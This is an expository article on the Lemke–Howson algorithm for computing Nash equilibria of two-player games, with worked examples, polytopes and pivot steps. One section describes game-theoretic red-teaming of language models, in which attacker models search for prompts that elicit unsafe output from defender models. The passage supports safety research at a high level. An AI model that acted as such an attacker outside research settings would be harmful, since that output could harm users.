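# The Lemke–Howson Algorithm: Computing Mixed Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games, and Its Use in Training Against Adversaries

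## The problem to be solved: two payoff matrices and a pair of mixed strategies

The Lemke–Howson algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium of a game between two players who each have a finite list of strategies. *Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* (Lemke and Howson, 1964) introduced it as part of a proof that such an equilibrium always exists. The algorithm takes two tables of payoffs, one for each player, and returns the probabilities with which each player should use each strategy. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they train a model against an adversary that is also learning, and have to decide how to weight the versions of the model and the adversary that they have trained so far.

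### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

In a bimatrix game, the row player picks one of m pure strategies and the column player picks one of n, each without seeing the other's choice. If they pick row i and column j, the row player receives a_ij and the column player receives b_ij, so two m × n matrices, A and B, fully describe the game. If B = −A, each player's payoff is the negative of the other's and the game is zero-sum. All other games are general-sum and require two matrices instead of one.

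Here is a small general-sum game with three rows and two columns. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Row 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

So A has rows (3, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 6), and B has rows (3, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0).

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. For the row player it is a list x = (x₁, …, x_m) of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, and for the column player it is a list y = (y₁, …, y_n) of the same kind. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. A pure strategy is the special case in which the support contains only one strategy.

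If the column player uses y, row i gives the row player an expected payoff of a_i1·y₁ + … + a_in·y_n, which is the i-th entry of the vector Ay, written (Ay)_i. The row player's expected payoff from the mixture x is xᵀAy, the average of these entries weighted by x. Similarly, the entries of xᵀB are the column player's expected payoffs from each column against x, and xᵀBy is the column player's expected payoff from the mixture y.

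A best response to y is a mixed strategy x that maximizes xᵀAy for fixed y. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x, y) in which each strategy is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both players may still do better with a pair that is not an equilibrium. In this game, row 2 against column 2 gives the row player 5 and the column player 4, and both get less in every equilibrium. This pair is not an equilibrium because the row player can get 6 by switching to row 3.

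### The best-response condition

The definition of equilibrium compares x with every other mixed strategy the row player could use, and there are infinitely many. It is enough to check the finitely many pure strategies, because a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy it plays with positive probability is a best response. The whole algorithm relies on this fact.

**Best-response condition.** Let u be the largest entry of Ay. Then x is a best response to y exactly when every row i in the support of x (the rows with x_i > 0) has expected payoff (Ay)_i = u.

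The proof takes one line of algebra. Because the x_i sum to 1,

xᵀAy = Σ x_i (Ay)_i = u − Σ x_i (u − (Ay)_i).

Each term of the last sum is a product of two nonnegative numbers, so xᵀAy cannot exceed u. It equals u exactly when every product is zero, that is, when each row i has either x_i = 0 or (Ay)_i = u. The row player can reach u by playing a row that earns it, so the best responses are exactly the strategies that satisfy this condition. The same argument with xᵀB in place of Ay covers the column player.

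Checking a proposed equilibrium requires computing m + n expected payoffs, one for each pure strategy. In the game above, that means three for the row player and two for the column player. If every pure strategy played with positive probability earns its player the maximum of these payoffs, the pair is an equilibrium, and neither player can gain by switching to another mixed strategy.

The condition also implies that a player who mixes over several strategies must be indifferent among them, and the opponent's probabilities create that indifference. The row player's probabilities x enter only into the column player's payoffs xᵀB. So if the row player's payoffs A change slightly and the supports stay the same, the column player's mixture changes but the row player's does not.

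Requiring each product x_i (u − (Ay)_i) to be zero means that every strategy is either unplayed or earns the best payoff. Lemke's *Bimatrix Equilibrium Points and Mathematical Programming* (1965) treats a wider class of problems defined by the same kind of condition. Given a matrix M and a vector q, the problem is to find nonnegative vectors z and w with Mz − w = q such that at least one of z_i and w_i is zero for every i. Bimatrix games fit this form, and so does minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints. The algorithm uses labels to track this condition as it follows its path.

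### The three equilibria of the example

The game above has three equilibria. The last two columns of the table hold the numbers that the best-response condition needs.

| x | y | Row payoffs Ay | Column payoffs xᵀB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2) |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | (3, 3, 2) | (8/3, 8/3) |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | (1/3, 2/3) | (3, 4, 4) | (12/5, 12/5) |

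In the last equilibrium, x = (0, 3/5, 2/5) and y = (1/3, 2/3). Against y, row 1 earns 3, row 2 earns 2·(1/3) + 5·(2/3) = 4, and row 3 earns 6·(2/3) = 4. Rows 2 and 3 are the best responses, and x puts weight only on them. Against x, column 1 earns 2·(3/5) + 3·(2/5) = 12/5 and column 2 earns 4·(3/5) + 0·(2/5) = 12/5. Both columns are best responses, so the column player may mix them in any proportion, including the 1/3 to 2/3 that keeps the row player indifferent between rows 2 and 3.

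The game has no other equilibria. Let q be the probability of column 2. Rows 1, 2 and 3 then earn 3, 2 + 3q and 6q, so row 1 alone is best when q is below 1/3, row 2 alone when q is between 1/3 and 2/3, and row 3 alone when q is above 2/3. When a single row is best, the row player plays it with certainty. The column player's unique best reply is column 1 to rows 1 and 3, and column 2 to row 2, so q must be 0 or 1. Row 1 is the only row that is still best after the column player's reply, which gives the equilibrium at q = 0. The rows tie for best only at q = 1/3 and q = 2/3. At each of these values, exactly one mixture of the tied rows makes the two columns equally good, which gives the two mixed equilibria.

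The three equilibria give the players different payoffs. In the order of the table, the row player gets 3, 3 and 4, and the column player gets 3, 8/3 and 12/5, so the row player prefers the last equilibrium and the column player prefers the first. This could not happen in a zero-sum game, where all equilibria give a player the same payoff. Each run of Lemke–Howson finds one equilibrium, which may not be the one either player prefers.

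Sweeping over q worked because the column player has only two strategies, so a single number describes the mixture. In general, the hard part is finding the right supports. Once we know that the supports are rows 2 and 3 and columns 1 and 2, the probabilities follow from linear equations. Solving 2y₁ + 5y₂ = 6y₂ with y₁ + y₂ = 1 gives y = (1/3, 2/3), and solving 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 4x₂ with x₂ + x₃ = 1 gives x = (0, 3/5, 2/5). But a 3 × 2 game has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of supports, and a 20 × 20 game has about a trillion. Support enumeration tries these pairs one by one, while Lemke–Howson uses a fixed rule to move from one candidate to the next.

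### Nondegenerate games

The algorithm is simplest to state for games without accidental ties. A game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy with a support of size k has more than k pure best responses. The example game is nondegenerate because each pure strategy has a single best response and no mixture of the two columns makes all three rows equally good.

A game can easily be degenerate. *Degenerate games*, a page in the documentation for Nashpy, a Python library for two-player games, gives a zero-sum example in which the row player's matrix has rows (0, −1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0). Rows 1 and 2 both earn 1 against the third column. The game is degenerate because the third column, a strategy with a support of size one, has two best responses.

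Raising the column player's payoff in row 1, column 2 of the example game from 2 to 3 creates such a tie, because row 1 then gives the column player 3 in either column. Row 1 is still a best response whenever q is at most 1/3, so x = (1, 0, 0) forms an equilibrium with every y = (1 − q, q) for q from 0 to 1/3. The first two equilibria in the table become the ends of a continuous segment of equilibria. This cannot happen in a nondegenerate game, which Lemke and Howson proved has a finite and odd number of equilibria.

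Nondegeneracy also implies that the two supports in an equilibrium have the same size. If x has a support of size k, it has at most k pure best responses, and the support of y must lie among them, so y's support is no larger than x's. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that x's support is no larger than y's. The equilibria in the table have supports of sizes 1 and 1, 2 and 2, and 2 and 2. Degenerate games still have equilibria, and the algorithm can handle these games with a careful rule for breaking ties.

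### Why the method stops at two players

With two players, the expected payoff to row i is (Ay)_i, a linear function of the single opponent's probabilities y. The condition that rows 2 and 3 are equally good is therefore a linear equation, which pivoting methods can solve.

A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, but some three-player games with whole-number payoffs have only irrational equilibria. With a third player, whose mixed strategy is z, the expected payoff to the first player's strategy i becomes Σ a_ijk·y_j·z_k, summed over all pairs j and k. This is linear in y if z is fixed, and linear in z if y is fixed, but both are unknown and the expression multiplies them together. Suppose one of the first player's strategies pays 1 when both opponents choose their first option and 0 otherwise, while another always pays 1/2. The first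 player is indifferent between the two when y₁·z₁ = 1/2. If both opponents choose their first option with the same probability, that probability must be 1/√2, which is irrational.

### The 1964 paper

Before the algorithm was developed, John Nash (1950) showed in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* that games with any finite number of players have at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. His proof used a fixed-point theorem from topology and gave no procedure for finding an equilibrium.

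Carlton Lemke (1920–2004) came to the problem from linear programming, the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. He taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and had invented the dual simplex method by 1954, according to his biography from INFORMS, the American operations-research society. He wrote the 1964 paper with J. T. Howson, Jr. Nash and Lemke shared the John von Neumann Theory Prize in 1978. According to the prize citation, reproduced in INFORMS's *Carlton E. Lemke*, the problem's nonlinearity seemed for many years to rule out numerical solutions for all but the simplest games.

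Lemke and Howson replaced the topology with algebra. Their constructive proof shows that an equilibrium exists by describing a finite series of steps that ends at one. The proof holds over any ordered field, so in practice a computer can carry out every step in exact fractions. Their abstract also describes an "efficient scheme", though later results on worst-case running time have qualified that description. In his 1965 paper, Lemke stressed that the technique, unlike those numerical analysts were used to, does not approach the answer by successive approximation or need any quantity to decrease along the way.

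### Why someone training against an adversary wants a pair of mixtures

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) studied a game between a classifier and an attacker who perturbs its inputs. It showed that one version of this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and concluded that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack. It proposed keeping several classifiers and drawing one at random for each input, so that an attack tuned to one of them often meets another. Mixing can also weaken the defense, because the attacker has more classifiers to target, so any gain depends on choosing the right probability for each classifier. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) then looked for ways to learn the most robust finite mixture of classifiers.

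For language models, the reason to want an equilibrium seems stronger. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats red-teaming, the search for prompts that elicit harmful output, as a zero-sum game in which the defender scores −1 for an unsafe response and 0 or more for a safe one. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. Otherwise, the attacker could always send a prompt that drew an unsafe response, so the equilibrium value would be at most −1, and the defender could do better by switching to a strategy that always responds safely. This argument assumes that such a strategy is available and that training has reached an exact equilibrium over all possible prompts. Neither assumption holds automatically, and an equilibrium among a few trained models does not guarantee safe responses to prompts that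 the attackers among them never send.

The two matrices nevertheless come from a handful of trained models. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a training method that keeps every strategy trained so far, scores each one against each opposing one, and trains new strategies against the resulting mixture. As *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) explains, finding the mixture is then a standard equilibrium problem over a payoff matrix. Three saved defenders and two saved attackers make a game the size of the example above. The mixture matters because a model trained against a single opponent can become narrow. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes policies that beat the latest opponent but are brittle against the rest of the population. It suggests this happens because the equilibrium itself often puts most of its weight on the latest opponent, so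 solving for an equilibrium does not guarantee a varied mixture.

Whether one matrix is enough depends on how the trainer sets the rewards. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that the objectives of attacker and defender language models are not exactly opposed. If the attacker's reward were the defender's with the sign reversed, the attacker could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. They train the two models directly and never solve a matrix game. But if someone saved several attackers and defenders trained this way and scored them against each other, the resulting matrices A and B would not be negatives of each other, and the linear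 program that solves zero-sum games would not apply.

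## Following the path by hand

A pair of mixed strategies is not an equilibrium if a player uses a pure strategy that is not a best response. The Lemke–Howson algorithm allows this for one chosen pure strategy while keeping every other one either unused or a best response, and it stops when the chosen strategy also meets this condition. Lloyd Shapley gave the standard picture of the method in *A Note on the Lemke-Howson Algorithm* (1974). He numbered the pure strategies and attached the numbers, called labels, to points in space. Savani and von Stengel use the same picture in *Unit Vector Games* (2015) and write that "every game theorist should know" Shapley's presentation.

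### Two ways to get a label

Number the rows 1 to m and the columns m+1 to m+n, so that each pure strategy has its own number. In the 3 × 2 example game, the rows are 1, 2 and 3, and the columns become 4 and 5. A mixed strategy has the label of a pure strategy in two cases:

- The pure strategy is the player's own, and the mixed strategy gives it probability zero.
- The pure strategy is the opponent's, and it is a best response to the mixed strategy.

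At the equilibrium x = (0, 3/5, 2/5), y = (1/3, 2/3), the row player's mixture x has label 1 because it leaves out row 1, and labels 4 and 5 because both columns are best responses to it. The column player's mixture y has labels 2 and 3 because rows 2 and 3 are the best responses to it. It lacks labels 4 and 5 because it uses both columns. Together, x and y have all five labels, so the pair is completely labelled.

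**Equilibria and labels.** A pair of mixed strategies (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is completely labelled.

To prove this, take any row i. The mixture x has label i when x_i = 0, and y has label i when row i is a best response to y, so the pair has label i exactly when row i is unplayed or a best response. The same holds for each column and its label. The pair therefore has all m + n labels exactly when every pure strategy that either player uses is a best response, which is the best-response condition for an equilibrium.

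In a small game, this is enough to find the equilibria by inspection. The column player's mixtures form a line, and only four points on it have two labels: the two ends and the two points where the best row changes. The row player's mixtures form a triangle, and five points in it have three labels. An equilibrium pairs a point of the triangle that has three labels with a point of the line that has the other two. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 2002) recommends this method for games up to 3 × 3. For larger games, the algorithm needs a starting point and a rule for moving, and both come from redrawing the line and the triangle as polytopes, which are regions with flat sides.

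### The best-response polytopes

Let v be the column player's best payoff against x. Every entry of Bᵀx (the same numbers as xᵀB, written as a column) is at most v, and the entries that equal v belong to the best responses. If v is positive, dividing x by v gives a vector whose entries are nonnegative and satisfy Bᵀx ≤ **1**, where **1** is a vector of ones. The best responses are now the columns whose inequality holds with equality. The payoff v has dropped out of the description, because the best payoff is always 1 after the division. Doing the same for y with the row player's best payoff u gives the two best-response polytopes:

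P = {x ≥ 0, Bᵀx ≤ **1**} and Q = {y ≥ 0, Ay ≤ **1**}.

The entries of a point in P or Q need not sum to 1. Dividing each entry by their sum gives a mixed strategy, and 1 divided by the sum is the other player's best payoff against it. For example, (0, 1/4, 1/6) is a point of P whose entries sum to 5/12. It represents the mixed strategy (0, 3/5, 2/5), and the column player's best payoff against it is 12/5.

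The division only works if u and v are always positive. This holds if A and B have no negative entries, no column of A is all zeros and no row of B is all zeros. These conditions also keep P and Q bounded. The example game meets them. In other games, the user first adds a constant c to every entry of a matrix. Adding 2, for instance, turns scores of −1 and 0 into 1 and 2. Because y sums to 1, adding c to A raises the payoff of every row by c, so the best responses stay the same. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, begin with this shift and note that it preserves all the equilibria.

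Sometimes a smaller change is enough. In *Geometry of Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, von Stengel adds 2 to every entry in one row of the column player's matrix. If that row is played with probability x₁, each column's expected payoff rises by 2x₁, so the comparison between columns does not change. Lemke and Howson worked with negative payoffs. Von Stengel explains that their regions were then unbounded, and their path started at the end of an infinitely long edge.

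Each polytope has m + n inequalities, one for each label. A point has a label when the corresponding inequality holds with equality. For the example game they are:

| Label | Inequality in P | Inequality in Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x₁ ≥ 0 | 3y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 1 |
| 2 | x₂ ≥ 0 | 2y₁ + 5y₂ ≤ 1 |
| 3 | x₃ ≥ 0 | 6y₂ ≤ 1 |
| 4 | 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 | y₁ ≥ 0 |
| 5 | 2x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1 | y₂ ≥ 0 |

P is a solid with six corners, or vertices, and Q is a pentagon. The vertices are the points with the most labels, three each in P and two each in Q.

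| Polytope | Vertex | Labels | As probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | none |
| P | (1/3, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | (1, 0, 0) |
| P | (0, 1/4, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (0, 1, 0) |
| P | (0, 0, 1/3) | 1, 2, 4 | (0, 0, 1) |
| P | (1/4, 1/8, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) |
| P | (0, 1/4, 1/6) | 1, 4, 5 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) |
| Q | (0, 0) | 4, 5 | none |
| Q | (1/3, 0) | 1, 5 | (1, 0) |
| Q | (2/9, 1/9) | 1, 2 | (2/3, 1/3) |
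| Q | (1/12, 1/6) | 2, 3 | (1/3, 2/3) |
| Q | (0, 1/6) | 3, 4 | (0, 1) |

### The artificial equilibrium

The two origins are new points that do not correspond to any mixed strategy, because a vector of zeros cannot be rescaled to sum to 1. The origin of P has labels 1 to m, since every x_i is zero, and the origin of Q has labels m+1 to m+n. The pair (0, 0) is therefore completely labelled, although it is not an equilibrium. This pair, called the artificial equilibrium, gives the algorithm a starting point that requires no work to find.

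It is also the only false solution. Suppose a completely labelled pair has x = 0. Then every entry of Bᵀx is 0, which is less than 1, so x has none of the column labels. Then y must have them all, so y = 0. By the same argument, y = 0 forces x = 0. In every other completely labelled pair, both points are nonzero and we can rescale them into probabilities. Some x_i is then positive, so label i must come from y, and (Ay)_i = 1. The largest entry of Ay is therefore 1, and the row labels of y mark the best responses. The same holds for x, so the rescaled pair is an equilibrium.

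### The path for missing label 2

The user chooses one label that the path may lack, called the missing label. Here it is label 2, the label of row 2. The algorithm starts at (0, 0) and moves along edges, changing only x or only y in each move. It leaves a vertex by dropping one label and keeping the others. It follows the edge until another inequality holds with equality, and the point gains that inequality's label.

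| Move | Label dropped | New point | Label picked up | Labels of x | Labels of y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | x = (0, 0, 0), y = (0, 0) | | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 1 | 2, from x | x = (0, 1/4, 0) | 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 5, from y | y = (0, 1/6) | 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3, from x | x = (0, 1/4, 1/6) | 4 | 1, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 4, from y | y = (1/12, 1/6) | 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 |

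In the first move, x₂ grows from zero while x₁ and x₃ stay at zero. The inequality for label 5 becomes 4x₂ ≤ 1 and the one for label 4 becomes 2x₂ ≤ 1, so the inequality for label 5 becomes tight first, at x₂ = 1/4. Now both x and y have label 5. Since the algorithm has just picked it up in P, it drops the other copy in Q. That move brings in label 3, which x already has, so the next move drops label 3 in P. The moves keep alternating in this way until the fourth brings back label 2 and the path ends. Dividing the final x and y by the sums of their coordinates gives the equilibrium ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)), in which the row player gets 4 and the column player gets 12/5.

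The same moves can also be read as the players responding to each other. Dropping label 2 brings row 2 into play. The best response to row 2 is column 2, so the column player starts to play column 2. The best response to column 2 is row 3, so the row player mixes in row 3 until the columns are equally good. The column player then mixes in column 1 until row 2 is as good as row 3.

After the second move, the pair represents row 2 against column 2, where the payoffs are 5 and 4. The path continues because the row player could still gain 1 by switching to row 3. Von Stengel describes an economic interpretation of this gap, which he credits to Robert Wilson and Antoon van den Elzen. In this interpretation, someone pays the row player a subsidy for using row 2, just large enough to make it as good as the best other row. With a subsidy of 1, row 2 against column 2 becomes an equilibrium. The subsidy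 is still 1 after the third move, because y has not changed, and it shrinks to zero during the fourth. The path would also have ended if the probability of row 2 had fallen to zero, because the row player would no longer be using the subsidized strategy. The column player never needs a subsidy.

### Why there is always exactly one way on

After the user picked label 2, each step of the path was determined. The same is true in every nondegenerate game. To show this, we first restate nondegeneracy in terms of labels. A mixed strategy x with support of size k has m − k labels from its unplayed rows. If it had more than m labels, it would have more than k pure best responses, which nondegeneracy rules out. So no point of P has more than m labels and, by the same reasoning, no point of Q has more than n.

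In a nondegenerate game, each label of a point also adds an independent equation. P has m dimensions, so at most one point has any given set of m labels. If such a point exists, it is a vertex. Dropping one of its labels leaves m − 1 equations, which describe a single edge leading away from it. P is bounded, so the edge has a second end, where exactly one new inequality holds with equality and adds a label. This label cannot be the one dropped, or two vertices would have the same m labels. The same is true in Q, with n in place of m.

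Consider all pairs of vertices (x, y) that have every label except possibly k. Each pair has m + n labels, counting repeats: m from x and n from y. There are two cases.

If the pair has all m + n labels, each label appears exactly once. The only label we may drop is k, so exactly one edge leads away from the pair. That edge is in P if x has label k and in Q if y has it.

If the pair lacks only label k, the other m + n − 1 labels fill m + n places, so exactly one label appears twice, once in x and once in y. Dropping either copy keeps every label except k, while dropping any other label would leave a second label missing. The path therefore has exactly two edges at the pair, one in each polytope.

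When the path reaches a pair that lacks k, it has just picked up the duplicate label in one polytope. Dropping that copy would retrace the same edge, so the path must drop the copy in the other polytope. The moves therefore alternate between P and Q.

A larger example appears in *Best response polytopes*, a chapter of an online textbook. A leaker chooses between three ways of taking data out of an organisation, and a defender chooses between three kinds of monitoring. The game is general-sum because an attempt can fail without the defender detecting it. With missing label 1, the first move keeps labels 2 and 3 and goes to the only other vertex that has both. The full path picks up labels 6, 2, 5, 3, 4 and 1, in that order, and ends after six moves at an equilibrium in which both players use all three strategies.

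This game is degenerate because two of the leaker's methods succeed with probability 4/5 against email filtering, which gives the vertex for that defence four labels instead of three. The path in the chapter never reaches this vertex, so the tie doesn't affect it. A tie does affect the path in the modified example game from the previous section, where row 1 gives the column player a payoff of 3 in either column. If the missing label is 1, the first move goes to (1/3, 0, 0) and picks up labels 4 and 5 together. Both are now duplicates, so the algorithm needs a tie-breaking rule to determine which one to drop.

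von Stengel notes that a game is nondegenerate with probability one if each payoff is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, because a tie would require some payoff to satisfy an exact equation. A game whose payoffs take only a few values may be degenerate, and this can be hard to check in advance. Kontogiannis and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a bimatrix game is degenerate is NP-complete, so no known fast method works for every game.

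### Why the path ends at an equilibrium

A path that always has a next step could still cycle. To rule this out, suppose the path returns to a pair it has already visited, and consider the first time this happens.

If the pair lies in the middle of the path, the path has already used both of its edges, one to arrive and one to leave. To arrive again, the path would need a third edge or would have to reverse along an edge it had just taken, and neither is possible. If the pair is the starting point (0, 0), the path used its only edge to leave. Returning along that edge would mean passing through the path's second pair again first, so (0, 0) could not be the first repeated pair.

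The path therefore never repeats a pair, and since P and Q have finitely many vertices, it must stop. It can always continue from a pair that lacks k, so it stops only at a completely labelled pair. The path cannot return to (0, 0), so this pair is an equilibrium. This proves that every nondegenerate game has an equilibrium, without using the fixed-point theorem in Nash's proof.

Because no quantity has to improve along the path, the row player's best payoff can fall. In the example, it drops from 6 after the second move to 4 at the end. The proof guarantees that the path ends, but not that it ends soon, since the number of vertex pairs can grow exponentially with the size of the game. In the example, the path visits five of the 30 pairs.

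### Why the number of equilibria is odd

The path from (0, 0) may not visit every pair that has all labels except possibly k. In the example, 8 of the 30 vertex pairs have all labels except possibly 2, and the path visits five of them. The other three form a second path, which starts at the equilibrium ((1, 0, 0), (1, 0)), whose points have labels 2, 3, 4 and 1, 5. Dropping label 2 from x leads to (1/4, 1/8, 0) and picks up label 5. Dropping the other copy of label 5 from y leads to (2/9, 1/9) and picks up label 2. The path ends at this pair, which normalizes to the equilibrium ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)).

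The four ends of the two paths are the artificial equilibrium and the game's three equilibria. The same counting argument shows that every nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. Each qualifying pair has one or two edges, so the pairs and edges form separate paths and closed cycles. The ends of the paths are the completely labelled pairs. Every path has two ends, so the number of completely labelled pairs is even. One of them is the artificial equilibrium, (0, 0), and the rest are equilibria of the game.

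The number of equilibria is also finite. An equilibrium needs all m + n labels, and x can supply at most m of them and y at most n. So x has exactly m and y exactly n, which makes both of them vertices, of which there are finitely many. Lemke and Howson announced this result in their abstract. According to *Best response polytopes*, Wilson extended the algorithm and the odd-number result to games with more players in 1971, and John Harsanyi gave another proof of the result in 1973.

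The number of equilibria, though odd, can be very large. Von Stengel gives the example of a game where each player has n strategies and both get 1 if they choose the same number and 0 otherwise. Here P and Q are n-dimensional cubes, and each of the 2ⁿ corners of P is completely labelled when paired with the same corner of Q. Excluding the origin leaves 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, or 1,048,575 for a 20 × 20 game.

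If a search of a nondegenerate game finds an even number of equilibria, the theorem implies that it has missed at least one. Dropping a label from any equilibrium already found starts a path that leads either to another equilibrium or back to (0, 0). The two ends of every path have opposite signs, called indices, so a path from a given equilibrium can end only at a point with the opposite index.

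## Carrying out the pivots: equations, ties and exact arithmetic

In a game with hundreds of strategies, nobody can draw the polytopes or list their vertices, so a program stores two systems of linear equations, one for P and one for Q. Each step, called a pivot, rewrites one of the systems and moves one of the two points along an edge.

### Slack variables, basic variables and the ratio test

To turn an inequality into an equation, we add a nonnegative variable equal to the difference between its two sides, called a slack variable. With a vector s of slacks for P and a vector r for Q, the polytopes become

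Bᵀx + s = **1** and Ay + r = **1**, with x, y, r and s all nonnegative.

Each slack takes the label of its inequality as its subscript. From here on, the column player's variables also use their labels as subscripts, so y₁ and y₂ in the example game become y₄ and y₅. Solving for the slacks gives the starting equations.

| Equations for x | Equations for y |
| --- | --- |
| s₄ = 1 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃ | r₁ = 1 − 3y₄ − 3y₅ |
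| s₅ = 1 − 2x₁ − 4x₂ | r₂ = 1 − 2y₄ − 5y₅ |
| | r₃ = 1 − 6y₅ |

The variables on the left are basic and those on the right are nonbasic. Setting the nonbasic variables to zero gives a vertex, where each basic variable equals the constant in its equation. A variable with value zero corresponds to an inequality that holds with equality, so the indices of the nonbasic variables are the labels of the vertex. At the start, the labels are 1, 2 and 3 for x, and 4 and 5 for y.

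Every label belongs to two variables, called partners, one in each system: xᵢ and rᵢ for a row, and yⱼ and sⱼ for a column. A pair of points is completely labelled exactly when, for every label, at least one of the two partners is zero.

In a pivot, a nonbasic variable enters the basis and a basic variable leaves it. The entering variable grows from zero while the other nonbasic variables stay at zero. Some basic variables shrink as it grows, and none of them may become negative. If the equation for a basic variable has constant c and the entering variable has coefficient −d in it, with d positive, the basic variable reaches zero when the entering variable reaches c/d. The minimum ratio test computes c/d for every such equation, and the variable with the smallest ratio leaves. Choosing a variable with a larger ratio would make some other variable negative and take the point outside the polytope.

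### The steps of the algorithm

Von Stengel states the method in a form close to this one.

1. If necessary, add a constant to each payoff matrix to meet the positivity conditions of the previous section. Write the two systems with all the slacks basic.
2. Choose a missing label k. The first entering variable is x_k if k is a row and y_k if k is a column.
3. Use the minimum ratio test in the entering variable's system to find the leaving variable.
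4. Solve the leaving variable's equation for the entering variable, and substitute the result into the other equations of that system.
5. If the variable that left has index k, stop. Divide x and y by the sums of their entries to get the equilibrium. Otherwise, the partner of the variable that left enters next. Return to step 3.

Step 5 contains the complementary rule. The partner always lies in the other system, which is why the path alternates between P and Q.

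The simplex method for linear programming uses the same equations and ratio test, but it chooses the entering variable differently. It maximises a linear function and can bring in any nonbasic variable that would increase that function, often with several to choose from. Lemke–Howson has no function to maximise, and after the user chooses k, it has no choice of entering variable.

George Dantzig, who developed the simplex method in 1947, at first rejected moving along edges because he thought there would be far too many. An online game-theory textbook quotes his recollection in its appendix on integer pivoting.

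### The example game in four pivots

With missing label 2, x₂ enters first. The table shows the ratios compared at each pivot.

| Pivot | Enters | Ratios | Leaves | Partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x₂ | s₄: 1/2; s₅: 1/4 | s₅ | y₅ |
| 2 | y₅ | r₁: 1/3; r₂: 1/5; r₃: 1/6 | r₃ | x₃ |
| 3 | x₃ | s₄: (1/2)/3 = 1/6 | s₄ | y₄ |
| 4 | y₄ | r₁: (1/2)/3 = 1/6; r₂: (1/6)/2 = 1/12 | r₂ | stop |

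In the first pivot, s₅ leaves because it reaches zero when x₂ is only 1/4. Solving its equation for x₂ and substituting into the equation for s₄ gives

x₂ = 1/4 − (1/2)x₁ − (1/4)s₅ and s₄ = 1/2 − 2x₁ − 3x₃ + (1/2)s₅.

The partner of s₅ is y₅, so the second pivot takes place in the other system. Here r₃ leaves at 1/6, and the equations for y become

y₅ = 1/6 − (1/6)r₃, r₁ = 1/2 − 3y₄ + (1/2)r₃ and r₂ = 1/6 − 2y₄ + (5/6)r₃.

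Next x₃ enters, as the partner of r₃. It does not appear in the equation for x₂, so only s₄ limits it, and it stops at 1/6. Then y₄ enters, as the partner of s₄, and r₂ limits it to 1/12. Since r₂ has index 2, the run ends with these equations.

| Equations for x | Equations for y |
| --- | --- |
| x₂ = 1/4 − (1/2)x₁ − (1/4)s₅ | y₄ = 1/12 − (1/2)r₂ + (5/12)r₃ |
| x₃ = 1/6 − (2/3)x₁ − (1/3)s₄ + (1/6)s₅ | y₅ = 1/6 − (1/6)r₃ |
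| | r₁ = 1/4 + (3/2)r₂ − (3/4)r₃ |

Setting every variable on the right to zero gives x = (0, 1/4, 1/6) and y = (1/12, 1/6). Rescaling them as before gives the equilibrium ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)), with payoffs of 4 for the row player and 12/5 for the column player.

The remaining slack, r₁ = 1/4, is the fraction by which row 1's payoff falls short of the best payoff. The best payoff is 4, so row 1 earns 3. Likewise, the subsidy from the previous section is r₂ times the row player's best payoff.

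The lecture notes *Equilibrium Computation* work through a game with the same matrix A, but the column player's payoffs for column 2 against rows 2 and 3 are 6 and 1 instead of 4 and 0. The same variables enter and leave in the same order. The equations for y contain only A, so y is the same, while x changes to (0, 1/3, 2/3).

### What a tie does

In a nondegenerate game, only one variable has the smallest ratio. If two variables tie, both reach zero but only one can leave. The other stays basic with value zero, and the vertex has one label too many. The choice of leaving variable determines which partner enters next, and therefore which path the algorithm follows.

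The modified example game, in which row 1 gives the column player 3 in either column, has such a tie. Its equations for x are

s₄ = 1 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃ and s₅ = 1 − 3x₁ − 4x₂.

With missing label 1, x₁ enters, and the ratios for s₄ and s₅ are both 1/3, so either can leave. If s₄ leaves, y₄ enters next, r₁ leaves at a ratio of 1/3, and the run stops after two pivots at row 1 against column 1. If s₅ leaves instead, the run takes five pivots and ends at ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)). Both results are equilibria, so in a degenerate game the tie-breaking rule can affect which equilibrium is found as much as the missing label does.

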